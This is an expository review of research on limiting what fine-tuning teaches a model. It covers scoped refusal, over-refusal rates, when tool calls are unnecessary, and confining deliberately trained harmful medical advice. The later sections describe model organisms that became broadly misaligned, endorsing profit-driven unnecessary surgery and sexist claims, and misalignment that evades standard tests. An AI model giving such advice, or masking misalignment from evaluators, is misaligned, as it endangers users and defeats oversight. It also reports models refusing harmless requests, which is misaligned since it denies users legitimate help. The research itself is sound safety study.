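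Yunis and colleagues also found rerouting hard to tune. A small change in the number of training steps could alter its performance sharply, and the best layers to target differed between models. They recommend supervised fine-tuning or a probe as the default, and rerouting mainly when varied examples are hard to obtain. However, the probe did poorly on the smallest of three Llama models, which had one billion parameters.

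### News summaries only

A company might want to limit a model to part of one kind of task. In the extended version of their paper, Yunis and colleagues trained Mistral to summarise news articles and decline everything else, including other summarisation tasks. These other summarisation tasks are the near-scope prompts, and only some of the training sets included them.

Without near-scope examples in the training data, supervised fine-tuning and DPO did not reliably decline the other summaries, while the probe and both versions of rerouting did well. Adding these examples made DPO very strong. Results were similar in a parallel test on a single sentiment task, where all the trained methods declined other sentiment tasks once the training data included such tasks, and rerouting did best when it did not.

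However, near-scope examples could not replace the distant ones. When other summaries were the only rejected prompts, both versions of rerouting did very poorly on unrelated requests, while DPO did quite well. Rerouting was among the best methods in the sentiment test under the same conditions, so the failure depends on the task. Winston's program would have excluded remote cases because it rejects any scene that lacks a required feature, whatever else is wrong with the scene. But a network that has learned to decline to summarise a dialogue may not have learned to decline a maths problem.

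The test of whether the model accepts permitted requests is probably too easy. Each task in Super-NaturalInstructions comes with its own instruction, so a model that accepts only one task can learn to recognise that wording. The accepted test prompts are new but belong to the same task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would answer a legitimate request phrased differently, such as a customer asking for a news summary in other words. It measures generalization to unseen kinds of request only for those the model should decline.

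### Declining only part of a subject

Later work uses the same broad approaches. *SCOPE* (2026) develops the probe further so that a service can reject a request before the model starts writing. It also tests limits ranging from distant subjects to fine differences of intent. *Steering to Say No* (2026) adjusts the activations of models that handle both images and text, and reports wrongly declined requests separately from successful refusals.

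Rerouting can spread to harmless requests near the boundary if nothing in training prevents it. Zou and colleagues' original recipe already included XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, among the prompts whose activations they wanted to preserve. *X-Boundary* (2025) found that models still confused harmless requests near the boundary with harmful ones unless the training loss explicitly separated the two. With that separation, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly refused harmless requests at an average rate 20.05% lower than with circuit breakers.

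In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence on near-scope examples. They wanted Qwen3-8B, an open model, to decline requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. Here refusal is the new behaviour, and training should preserve the ordinary answers. Training on refusals alone raised the rate of wanted refusals from 9.47% to 84.75%, but the model also went from declining 2% of safe XSTest prompts to declining 74%.

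López-Ávila and colleagues rewrote each manipulative prompt in two ways, once as a paraphrase that the model should refuse and once as a harmless request on the same topic. They trained the model with cross-entropy on the refusals and a KL penalty on the harmless prompts, then tested it on 1,539 pairs from an earlier collection with different subtopics. Adding the rewritten pairs to the training data reduced refusals of harmless requests from 32.94% to 4.16%, but it also reduced refusals of manipulative prompts from 91.88% to 87.72%. The training sets also differed in other ways, so the pairs may not explain the whole change.

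A better-matched comparison in the same study varied the source of the ordinary answers. The model declined 38 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts (15.2%) when the answers came from an outside source, and 13 (5.2%) when it had written its own answers to prompts from that source. Both versions used the KL penalty, so the answers mattered only as contexts for the penalty. The model's own answers are probably closer to the contexts it reaches when it writes.

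## Teaching a model when no tool call is needed

Many assistants can use tools such as a weather service or a customer database. The developer lists the functions in the prompt, each with a name, a description and its parameters. The model calls a function by writing its name and the values to pass to it, and software then runs the call and returns the result. For each request, the model can call a function, ask the user for a missing value, or explain that none of the functions fits.

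The behaviour to limit here is calling a function. A request is in scope if a listed function can serve it, and out of scope otherwise. A request is near-scope if a listed function is close to what the user needs but does the wrong thing, or if a function would fit but the user has left out a required value. Developers can produce thousands of such examples and vary their share of the training data, and a program can check whether the model made a call.

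Most studies test their models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Call accuracy is how often the model writes the correct call when one is needed. Irrelevance detection is how often the model makes no call when no suitable function is available. Either score alone can mislead. In results from September 2024, a Mistral model that was forced to call something scored 0.34% on irrelevance detection, while a small DeepSeek model scored 100% because it almost never produced a valid call.

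### Training on successful calls

If every training example ends in a call, a model that always calls fits the data perfectly. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, note that most public datasets contain many examples of calling a listed function and far fewer of calling none. After training on about 816,000 function-calling examples, the 500-million-parameter model in *HobbyLM* (2026) made a call for 77.8% of the requests that suited a listed function, but avoided a call for only 15.3% of those that didn't.

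Adding ordinary chat data helps less than its volume suggests. In *Enhancing Function-Calling Capabilities in LLMs*, Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 110,000 function-calling examples, then repeated the training with 110,000 ordinary instructions added. Irrelevance detection rose from 38% to 50% with one prompt format and from 27% to 40% with another. In the format the paper illustrates, ordinary instructions come without a function list. A model could therefore fit them all by learning to call a function whenever the prompt lists any, which is wrong for every irrelevance item.

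### One request, two function lists

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, describe a family of small function-calling models and illustrate the task with a sum. Two of their examples form a contrastive pair:

| Request | Functions listed | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| What is 1 + 2? | add, mult | add(a=1, b=2) |
| What is 1 + 2? | mult | No call |

Both examples have the same request, so the model can't use its wording to decide whether to call a function. A model that calls a function for every arithmetic question, or whenever any function is listed, gets the second example wrong. But the pair also fits the rules "never call mult" and "never call when the list has only one function". A third example that calls mult to compute 3 × 4, with only mult listed, would rule out both.

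Removing the correct function from an existing call example turns it into one where the model should make no call, with almost no extra work. Lin and colleagues started from 60,000 call examples produced by the pipeline in *APIGen* (2024). They sampled 7,500, deleted the correct function from each list of available functions, and replaced the target with an empty list of calls. These examples made up 11% of the enlarged training set. The method can mislabel an example if another listed function would also do the job.

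Lin and colleagues also replaced function and parameter names with random strings during training, so the model had to rely on the descriptions. Names plausibly cause errors near the boundary. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports 17, 11 and 6 unwanted calls from three models on 240 irrelevance items. In every case, the function's name or parameters overlapped with the request. Such overlap can be superficial. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reproduces an irrelevance item that gives a triangle's base and height and asks for its area, but the only function listed calculates body mass index from weight and height.

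### How large a share

Lin and colleagues trained a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, varying the share that were no-call examples. Irrelevance detection and call accuracy moved in opposite directions as the share changed. The overall score was best at about 10%, though they warn that this figure may differ for other models and datasets. The best share also depends on how BFCL weights its categories. Because the total was fixed, each added no-call example replaced a call example.

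Other studies give before-and-after figures. The rows use different parts and versions of BFCL, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Study and model | Out-of-scope data added | Irrelevance detection | Call accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Hsu and colleagues, 7B, functions in a separate part of the prompt | 1,000 examples, 0.5% of the data | 37.5% → 57.5% | 85.3% → 84.8% |
| The same model, functions in the system prompt | 1,000 examples, 0.5% of the data | 47.5% → 65.4% | 84.6% → 83.4% |
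| Ross and colleagues, 4B, supervised | One third of tool examples | 41.1% → 67.5% | 57.9% → 51.7% |
| Ross and colleagues, 8B, supervised | One third of tool examples | 36.3% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 57.5% |
| *HobbyLM*, 0.5B | Multi-turn conversations, 21% of the data | 15.3% → 90.7% | 22.7% → 0.7% |

The 1,000 no-call examples in the first two rows were made by deleting the needed function. They had a large effect, though they were only half a percent of the data. The model in these rows begins each response with one of two special markers, meaning "answer" or "use a tool". The no-call examples stop after the "answer" marker, so nobody has to write a reply for them. Adding the markers without these examples had lowered irrelevance detection by 12 points in one prompt format and raised it by 8 in the other, so part of the later gain may be recovery from that drop or variation between training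 runs.

The smallest model hardly learned a boundary. Its new data consisted of whole conversations, so the 21% isn't strictly a share of no-call examples, but the result fits a model that can't tell the two kinds of request apart. *HobbyLM* concludes that rigid calling and abstention trade off at this size, and the deployed version makes a call whenever the prompt supplies tools.

Larger models can also become too cautious. When Ross and colleagues made no-call examples by randomly pairing function lists with unrelated requests, their four-billion-parameter model began calling functions too rarely. For their main dataset, they settled on two call examples for every example in which the model asks a question or declines.

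### Asking, declining and preference training

BFCL's irrelevance score records only whether the model made a call. Ross and colleagues' When2Call dataset also tests what the model does instead. Each original question needs a call, and a language model wrote two variations of it. One leaves out a required value, so the tested model should ask for it. The other is a related question that the function can't answer, so the tested model should say it can't help. For example, a function that retrieves student records may not be able to retrieve grades.

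The supervised training set has 2,000 examples of each kind. For preference training, Ross and colleagues used 4,500 examples that need a call, 3,000 that need a question and 3,000 that need an admission of inability. Each example pairs the correct response with a response of the wrong kind. To protect call accuracy, they added an equal amount of data in which the preferred response is a correct call and the rejected one has missing or wrong arguments, or leaves out some of the calls.

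The test shows a model four possible responses and takes the one to which it gives the highest probability. These are the shares of correct choices for the eight-billion-parameter model, calculated from the published counts:

| Correct response | Ordinary tool training | Supervised, with When2Call | Preference training, with When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a function | 97% | 88% | 77% |
| Ask for the missing value | 27% | 71% | 64% |
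| Say that it is unable to help | 17% | 40% | 66% |

Preference training was the best at teaching models to decline, but it also reduced correct calls the most. On BFCL, however, the preference-trained model had slightly higher call accuracy than the model with ordinary tool training (62.5% against 62.2%), and its irrelevance detection was 78.1%. Results on the two tests can differ because BFCL also checks the arguments, and the added data trained the model directly on those. The fixed wording of the four responses also affected the scores. The preference-trained model's F1 score, averaged over the kinds of response, rose from 52.4 to 66.1 when the models wrote their own responses and GPT-4 Turbo classified them.

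If the multiple-choice figures are right, preference training is worthwhile only for some assistants. Compared with the model given ordinary tool training, the preference-trained model missed 21 more of every 100 needed calls but made 33 fewer unwanted calls per 100 unanswerable requests. If both mistakes are equally bad, preference training is better only when unanswerable requests exceed about 38% of the total. That threshold would be much lower for a developer whose functions send money or delete files.

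The comparison doesn't establish that preference training is the better method, since the two versions also differed in their data. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran a closer test in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They continued training one fine-tuned Qwen3-4B model in four ways, each for 300 steps. One version received only more good examples. The other three also learned from pairs of good and bad actions, using DPO or one of two losses that suppress the bad action. None of the three beat the version with only good examples on any held-out set of tasks. Unneeded calls were only one of many kinds of mistake among the bad actions, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from no-call data in particular.

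### Functions and domains outside the training data

A model that handles its own developer's functions correctly may still have learned the wrong limit on when to call them. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B on tasks for an office assistant with 18 tools, mixed with public function-calling data. The model completed 99.4% of new office tasks, but its accuracy on the BFCL requests written by the benchmark's own team fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. The public data contained stock refusals, such as statements that no suitable tool was available, and the model had learned from them not to call. The researchers removed 1,751 conversations with such refusals, about 8% of the training set, and capped other no-call examples. This raised accuracy to 84.8% but left the model worse at declining.

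In the first of two attempted fixes, they removed the needed tool from 299 office tasks and trained the model to decline these. It learned to decline when a tool was missing from the office set, but not when a request had nothing to do with the available tools. Removing the needed tool had worked better for Lin and colleagues, whose examples came from a large public collection of functions. The variety of functions may therefore matter more than how the examples are made.

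In the second repair, Kovalenko and Redchych took public requests that had ended in a call and replaced their tools with one to three others on a similar topic. They ran the original model on each request and kept its response as the target only if it declined. They then replaced some of the other public data with 1,500 of these near-scope examples, which made up 7% of the training set. Irrelevance detection returned to the original model's level, and the average BFCL score rose from 68.7 to 70.0, slightly above the original's. The filter removes requests that one of the new tools might serve, but it also removes any that the original model wrongly tried to serve, so the examples can preserve the old boundary but are unlikely to improve on it.

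The repair also made the model less reliable at asking for confirmation before irreversible actions. That habit was already fragile. On shopping tools that never appeared in training, the fine-tuned model completed more tasks than the original (83% against 74%), but it lost much of its habit of asking first because it had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. Stating in each tool's description whether its effects were reversible helped only a little.

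Unwanted calls remain common in newer models. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reported in April that top-tier models averaged 80.2% on BFCL's irrelevance items, while error rates among open-source models reached 37.5%. In May, *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested six small open models, including Qwen3.5-4B and Ministral-3-8B, on the 3,652 test prompts of When2Call. Only 1,295 of these need a call, but the models called between 1,993 and 3,318 times, so even the model that called least made at least 698 unwanted calls, on 30% of the prompts that needed none.

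### When the need for a call is a matter of judgement

Whether any function fits depends only on the request and the list, so the correct label is the same for every model, but whether a call is *needed* also depends on what the model can do without one. In the contrastive pair, Lin and colleagues treat calling add as the correct response to "What is 1 + 2?", though nearly any current model can answer that without a tool. Ross and colleagues left calculator questions out of When2Call because the right choice depends on how a developer weighs accuracy against computing cost.

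Researchers have begun to define the need for a tool call by experiment. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) sorts tasks by whether models can solve them without tools, and places the boundary where most models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a different paper with the same main title as the May study, compares a model's answers with and without a calculator. A call has positive utility if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, negative utility if it does the reverse, and neutral utility otherwise. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also judges need separately for each model. Models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and on 30.8% to 41.8% of questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

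Deleting functions can't produce training data for this boundary, because it makes a call impossible without making it unnecessary. To label each prompt, the developer has to run the model with and without the tool, and the labels go out of date as the model improves. The labels are also least reliable where near-scope examples would normally help most. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time without the tool, a label based on a single sampled answer will mark the call unnecessary 60% of the time and necessary 40%. Many such examples would teach the model to call the tool on about 40% of similar questions, without showing it which ones need the tool.

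When the boundary is a matter of judgement, the model's response in place of the call also matters. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave six models questions that they could answer from memory, with and without a related but unnecessary tool. Listing the tool reduced the share of questions they answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. An irrelevance score would count most of those failures as successes, and training on empty call lists would not correct them. For questions like these, the out-of-scope examples need to include the answer.

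## Confining bad medical advice to medicine

In one tool-calling experiment, 1,000 examples of not calling a function, half a percent of the training data, clearly reduced unwanted calls. Bad medical advice is much harder to confine. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to give harmful answers to medical questions and behave normally otherwise. Good advice on other subjects failed to keep the harm within medicine even when it made up five sixths of the training data, but a KL penalty on other subjects succeeded. The figures here for the medical experiments are interim results that the team released in 2025.

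### Why researchers build such a model

AI researchers train small models to have a fault they want to understand, much as biologists study diseases in mice and fruit flies. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues created narrow harmful datasets for this purpose. An earlier survey had shown that experts found emergent misalignment highly unexpected.

Ordinary fine-tuning on such a dataset produces the broadly misaligned model. It is harder to train a model that learns only the narrow rule from the same data, but researchers need one so that they can compare the two models' weights and losses to find out why fine-tuning produces the broad rule instead. A narrow model could also be useful in itself. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) suggests one that writes convincing wrong advice for testing medical students but grades their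 answers truthfully.

GPT-4o wrote medical questions on 12 topics, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. The team fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 6,000 of the harmful answers. The model then gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to new medical questions, and the rate was similar for topics that weren't in the training data. About 40% of its answers to general, open-ended questions that didn't ask for medical advice were also misaligned. Models trained on such data recommended unnecessary surgery as a way for doctors to earn extra money, and said that women must support men as leaders.

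### Mixing in good advice on other subjects

The team first tried data mixing, adding good advice from other fields to the bad medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical answers made up only a sixth of the data. With a smaller share, it learned neither the broad rule nor the narrow one well. Misaligned answers to general questions fell to 0% only when the team used twelve parts good advice to one part bad, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. In a talk on the work, Soligo and colleagues conclude that data mixing doesn't work.

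*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed correct and incorrect answers within a single subject, with no boundary between them, so similar questions sometimes got a good answer and sometimes a bad one. Broad misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were bad. In the medical mixture, every medical answer was bad and every other answer was good, so the boundary was clear, but misalignment appeared at an even lower share of bad answers. The two studies used different models, so the thresholds aren't strictly comparable. Still, if the model's answers had depended on the subject, it should have taken far more bad medical advice to cause misalignment elsewhere. The good advice seems to have mainly diluted the bad, without teaching the model to confine bad advice to medicine.

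### A KL penalty on matched examples

For the KL penalty, GPT-4o rewrote medical examples as parallel ones in other fields, such as finance. It rewrote each question along with its correct and incorrect answers and kept the structure as similar as possible, so each medical example and its counterpart form a contrastive pair. Training minimised the cross-entropy on the bad medical answers plus a weighted KL divergence from the reference model on the rewritten examples, including both their correct and incorrect answers.

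The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The penalty therefore didn't reduce the bad medical advice. The team's standard test consists of 400 answers to eight questions. If none is misaligned, the true rate is probably below 0.75% on those questions, but it could be higher on others.

With a weaker penalty, a model could score 0% on the general questions and still become broadly misaligned when the team scaled up the weights it had learned. The model had apparently learned the broad rule, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to affect the answers. With a stronger penalty, scaling no longer caused broad misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that data mixing can also leave misalignment that standard tests miss. Scaling is a convenient check because the evaluator doesn't have to guess which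 prompts might reveal the problem, but it requires access to the model's weights.

The penalty worked with LoRA adapters of rank 32 and rank 1 and with a steering vector, which have very different numbers of trainable parameters. All were placed at layer 24 of the model's 48 layers. The steering vector is a list of 5,120 numbers that the model adds to its activations. Its success is the most surprising of the three because the numbers are the same for every prompt. The vector alone can't distinguish medical questions from others, so the later layers must combine it with information about the prompt that is already in the model's activations. The narrow rule therefore doesn't need many new parameters, and a lack of capacity is unlikely to be what prevents ordinary fine-tuning from finding it.

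### Measuring the preference for the broad rule

Soligo and colleagues compared pairs of narrow and broad models to find out why training favours the broad rule. One comparison concerned efficiency, which is how much the learned weights reduce the loss for a given norm (overall size). They multiplied each model's learned weights by a range of factors and measured the loss on the bad medical answers. The narrow models usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than the broad models'. Fine-tuning starts with no change to the model and moves in small steps, so a rule that lowers the loss with a small change is probably easier to find.

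Another comparison tested stability. The team replaced the learned weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

where y is noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, the result has the same length as x but points in a different direction. With ε = 0.6, for example, it is 0.8x + 0.6y, which points about 37 degrees away from x. At every level of noise, the loss rose more for the narrow models than for the broad ones. A rule that survives such disturbances occupies a wider region of possible weights, which may also make it easier for training to find and keep.

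The third comparison found that, for the same norm, the broad rule changed the model's predictions on ordinary pre-training text more than the narrow one did (Soligo and colleagues). The broad models' answers were also about twice as far from the reference model's in KL divergence, on both medical and general questions. A small change to the weights therefore had an unusually large effect on behaviour, perhaps because pre-training had already linked many kinds of bad behaviour. People and characters who do one kind of harm in written text often do others, so a single representation of "bad" would help a model predict what they say next.

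Finally, when the team removed the KL penalty and continued training a narrow model on the bad medical answers, it became broadly misaligned again, both with a steering vector and with LoRA adapters. Training a broadly misaligned model with the penalty eventually made it narrow. Training can therefore produce a narrow model, but the model doesn't stay narrow if training continues without the penalty.

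This reversal is stronger evidence than the difference in loss. Adding a penalty to the training objective normally makes the main loss somewhat worse, so a higher loss on the medical data is expected. Once the penalty was removed, however, training could have lowered that loss while keeping the model narrow, but the model returned to the broad rule instead. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that they did not test whether the measures predict how a new model will generalise, and that they ran no pre-training experiments to support their ideas about pre-training.

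The broad rule may also be less general than its name suggests. Soligo and colleagues extracted directions for misalignment from the activations of several models. The directions from models trained on insecure code, medical advice and extreme sports were very similar, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Li and colleagues found a similar match between medical and financial advice in an Olmo model, with an average of 0.77, but the average for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. When Li and colleagues kept the content of the training data the same, the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice format. The medical model may therefore have learned something like "answer requests for advice badly", which would affect its answers to many open-ended questions but not everything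 it can do.

### The cost of an imperfect gate

One member of the team has tentatively suggested that the broad rule achieves a lower loss because the narrow rule requires an internal test of whether a question is medical, and that test will sometimes be wrong. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a few errors can outweigh many good predictions.

Invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the broad rule gives the trained answer a probability of 0.9 on every medical question, for a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The gated rule gives it a probability of 0.95 on the 95% of medical questions that the gate recognises, but only 0.01 on the 5% that it misses. The gated rule's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its loss is

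0.95 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.01) = 0.279

More than four fifths of that loss comes from the 5% of questions that the gate misses. Training on medical questions alone would therefore favour the broad rule, even though the gated rule gives the trained answer slightly more often.

However, a gate doesn't have to make these mistakes. When all the training data are medical, there is no penalty for a gate that opens whenever a question might be medical. Such a gate might treat a dental question about jaw pain as medical, and bad advice would then spread to dentistry. But it wouldn't open for a question about whom to invite to dinner, which is clearly not medical. Uncertainty about borderline cases could explain why the behaviour spreads to neighbouring subjects, but it explains much less well why it spreads to plainly non-medical questions.

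Mixing provides a further test. Suppose the gated rule does as well on other subjects as on medicine, with a loss of 0.279, and the broad rule gives the right answer there a probability of only 0.1, for a loss of 2.303. If s is the share of good advice on other subjects in the training data, the two rules have the same loss when

0.105 (1 − s) + 2.303 s = 0.279

which gives s ≈ 0.08. In this example, about 8% of good advice would be enough to make the gated rule the better fit. In the real experiment, good advice made up 83% of the data and the model still became broadly misaligned.

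The invented numbers would have to be very wrong to close that gap. With 83% good advice, the broad rule's loss would be 1.94, and the gated rule's loss would be that high only if its gate were wrong about 41% of all questions. A language model can surely tell medical questions from others better than that. If the broad rule were milder, giving the right answer on other subjects half the time, the gated rule would become better at about 30% good advice, still far less than 83%.

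A model could also ignore the subject and give bad advice as often as it occurs in the data. When a sixth of the answers are bad, this rule has a loss of 0.451, well above the gated rule's 0.279. When only one answer in 13 is bad, its loss falls to 0.271, and learning the gate no longer reduces the loss. This fits the finding that a model trained on twelve parts good advice to one part bad gave hardly any bad medical advice. An imperfect gate may help explain why heavy dilution failed to teach the narrow rule, and why training on medical advice alone favours the broad rule. It doesn't explain the broad misalignment when a sixth of the answers were bad.

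### What else could explain the failure of mixing

Domingues and colleagues say that researchers disagree about why narrow data generalise so broadly, and the mixing experiments don't isolate a cause. The explanations below are inferences from how the two methods differed and from related work.

The calculation with the gate shows which rule fits the data best, but training may not reach that rule. The broad rule lowers the loss on medical answers with a small change to the weights, so the model may learn it early. Training on the good advice would then have to undo part of that change while the model builds a gate. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) offers a related account, in which a learner keeps a simple rule until there are enough examples for a more complex rule's better predictions to outweigh its longer description. With a sixth of the answers bad, the gated rule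 in the invented case saves 0.17 nats per example compared with ignoring the subject, or about 1,000 nats over 6,000 examples. Nobody knows whether describing a gate would take more than that. The same paper argues that pre-training shortens the description of complex rules, because the model has already learned much of the structure they need. A chat model can already recognise medical questions, so the difficult part would be connecting that knowledge to how it answers.

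The KL penalty may also well have been a much stronger constraint than mixing in good answers. A mixture with five good answers for every bad one corresponds to a weight of 5 on the out-of-scope loss, while the most effective KL weight for the steering vector was a million. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the scale of the KL term depends on how the training code averages it. A developer can also raise the penalty's weight without changing the proportion of bad medical answers in the data, whereas mixing strengthens the constraint only by making bad answers rarer, and past a certain point the model stops learning them.

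The two methods also covered different answers. Mixing used only good answers, while the penalty also applied to the incorrect answers to the rewritten questions. If a model has already written the first sentence of a reckless answer about investments, the good answers give it no example of how to continue, but the penalty still compares its next words with those of the reference model. GPT-4o had written the good answers, so mixing pulled the model towards GPT-4o's way of answering, while the penalty pulled it towards its own earlier behaviour.

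The choice of questions may matter as well. GPT-4o matched the rewritten examples to the medical ones in structure, so the main difference between them was the subject. If the good advice used for mixing also differed in length, tone or type of question, the fine-tuned model could have told the two sets apart by those features and learned little about the subject. It might then have grouped an unfamiliar open-ended question with the medical ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) suggest that to learn when not to generalise, models need diverse out-of-scope examples that they can separate internally from the in-scope ones. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts in similar directions, and that the shifts are more alike when the prompts were more alike to begin with. They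 didn't test whether better-separated examples would stop the spread.

A fairer comparison of mixing and the KL penalty would use the same matched questions for both, take the ordinary answers from the reference model and give the out-of-scope examples the same weight. If mixing still failed, the reason would probably be that it lacks the extra information a KL penalty gets from comparing every possible next token. If mixing worked, the earlier failure would have come from the examples or their weight, and a developer who can only upload a data file could still confine the behaviour.

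### Fewer examples, later layers and early stopping

Some ways of limiting the spread don't need out-of-scope examples. Training for many passes on a handful of bad medical answers also produced narrow models. About four different examples worked for a rank-1 adapter, and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter. With rank 1, a fifth example was sometimes enough to cause broad misalignment. Perhaps so few examples let the model memorise particular kinds of answer without forming a broader rule. The method isn't very useful in practice, because these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

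The choice of layer had a similar drawback. A single adapter produced a broad model when trained at the central layers and could produce a narrow one when trained at layer 29, 30 or 31, but the narrow models gave little bad medical advice.

Stopping training early could help if a model learns the task before the behaviour spreads. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by saving copies of 12 open models during fine-tuning on insecure code. They also fine-tuned each model on secure code and compared the two versions on 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception and seeking power. For each model, they looked for the last saved copy whose completions were not significantly worse than those of the secure-code version. Seven of the training runs ended in broad misalignment. In five of them, the last acceptable copy had learned at least 90% of the coding behaviour, and the average across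 all seven was 93%.

Early stopping worked much less well for reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and one had no acceptable copy. For the other 11, the last acceptable copy came within the first four training steps and had achieved, on average, only 38.6% of the total reduction in training loss. The best had reached 72.4%. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between medical advice and their test, which includes questions about human safety and harm. Part of what they measured may therefore be close to the behaviour they had trained.

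Results were better on TruthfulQA, which is further from medicine. Seven models became less truthful after the medical training, but four of them had a saved copy that achieved at least 90% of the reduction in training loss without becoming less truthful. The paper reports four out of six because it leaves out the model with no acceptable copy. Early stopping may therefore prevent some of the effects that bad medical advice has far from medicine, but it doesn't produce a model that has fully learned the advice and is otherwise unchanged.

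Early stopping can also hide the behaviour without removing it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested two models trained on insecure code, using system prompts meant to bring out misalignment, such as an instruction to be evil. With three of these prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. In DeepSeek-V3.1, however, the early-stopped version's rate when told to be evil was 45%, much closer to the secure-code version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%.

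Longer training can also undo other protections. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrains selected internal features of a model during fine-tuning. This worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued. A developer who relies on such a constraint still needs to recheck the model after any further training.

Customers of a fine-tuning service often can't save copies of the model during training, but they may be able to lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding behaviour. They tried only one reduced rate and didn't repeat the experiment with medical advice.

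Changing the learning rate during training has been less promising. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice using five types of schedule. Some repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, which might have moved the model from a broad solution to a narrower one. The researchers looked for pairs of runs where the run with lower training loss was also better aligned. On tests with at least 200 questions, the largest such alignment advantage was between 1.5 and 4.1 points on a 100-point scale. It was 16 to 17 points on a test with only 24 questions, which Zhang and colleagues consider too few for a reliable figure.

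The runs that learned the financial advice better were generally also more misaligned. The correlation between training loss and alignment score reached 0.84 on the largest harmfulness test. A schedule that seems to protect the model may therefore only reduce how much it learns. The study covered one model and one dataset, so other schedules or data might still lead to a narrow solution. But every schedule tested minimised the same loss on the same financial examples, none of which showed the model how to behave outside finance.

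## Protecting behaviour with a few hundred out-of-scope examples

To keep bad advice within medicine, Soligo and colleagues applied their KL penalty to rewritten versions of the medical examples. A developer who doesn't know where a behaviour will spread may have no such matched set, only a small collection of generally good answers. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to use such a collection.

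Azarbal and colleagues want the trained model to do well on new examples of the task, improve at related skills outside it, and stay aligned outside it. Some generalisation beyond the task is therefore welcome, unlike with the emoji rule. A model trained on one kind of maths problem should get better at other kinds without picking up bad habits. Their out-of-scope examples made up less than 25% of the training data and did not reliably cover the situations in which the unwanted behaviour appeared. They argue that a practical method has to work under these limits, since a developer's examples will always be few compared with the situations a model may encounter.

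They tested seven methods, counting data mixing with and without extra weight as one. The KL penalty, the hidden-state penalty and gradient projection work as in the earlier table of objectives. A version of DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers to the out-of-scope prompts while it learns the task from ordinary examples. Safe LoRA adjusts the LoRA weights by projecting them onto directions derived from the difference between a base model and its aligned chat version. O-LoRA trains one adapter on the task and another on the out-of-scope data, and keeps the two from overlapping. O-LoRA did so poorly that they left it out of their plots.

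The researchers tried several weights for each method that has one to tune. One method beats another if its models are better aligned at the same level of task learning. This comparison is fairer than a single score per method, because almost any method can look safe if its weight is high enough to stop the model from learning.

### Bad medical advice and about 300 general examples

In the first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the harmful medical advice that Soligo and colleagues had used, again aiming to confine the harm to medicine. The out-of-scope data were about 300 general examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

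GPT-4.1 nano scored the answers from 0 to 100. The original model never scored below 80, so the researchers counted any answer below that as misaligned, even if it was only somewhat worse than before. To measure how well a model had learned the task, they used eight rephrased questions from the medical dataset. The task score therefore shows that a model learned what it was trained on, but is weaker evidence about its advice on other medical topics.

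Simply mixing in the general examples made the model slightly less aligned outside medicine. Giving the examples more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the bad medical advice. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods, though a developer can apply it after training.

These results agree with the earlier finding that a KL penalty confines bad medical advice better than mixing does. Here the general examples were not rewritten versions of the medical ones, so the penalty evidently also works with examples that resemble the in-scope data much less closely. But stronger protection outside medicine came with less frequent bad advice inside it, a tradeoff that Soligo and colleagues did not see. Longer training with the penalty reduced this tradeoff. The two studies also used different models and thresholds, so the difference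 in their results may not come from the examples.

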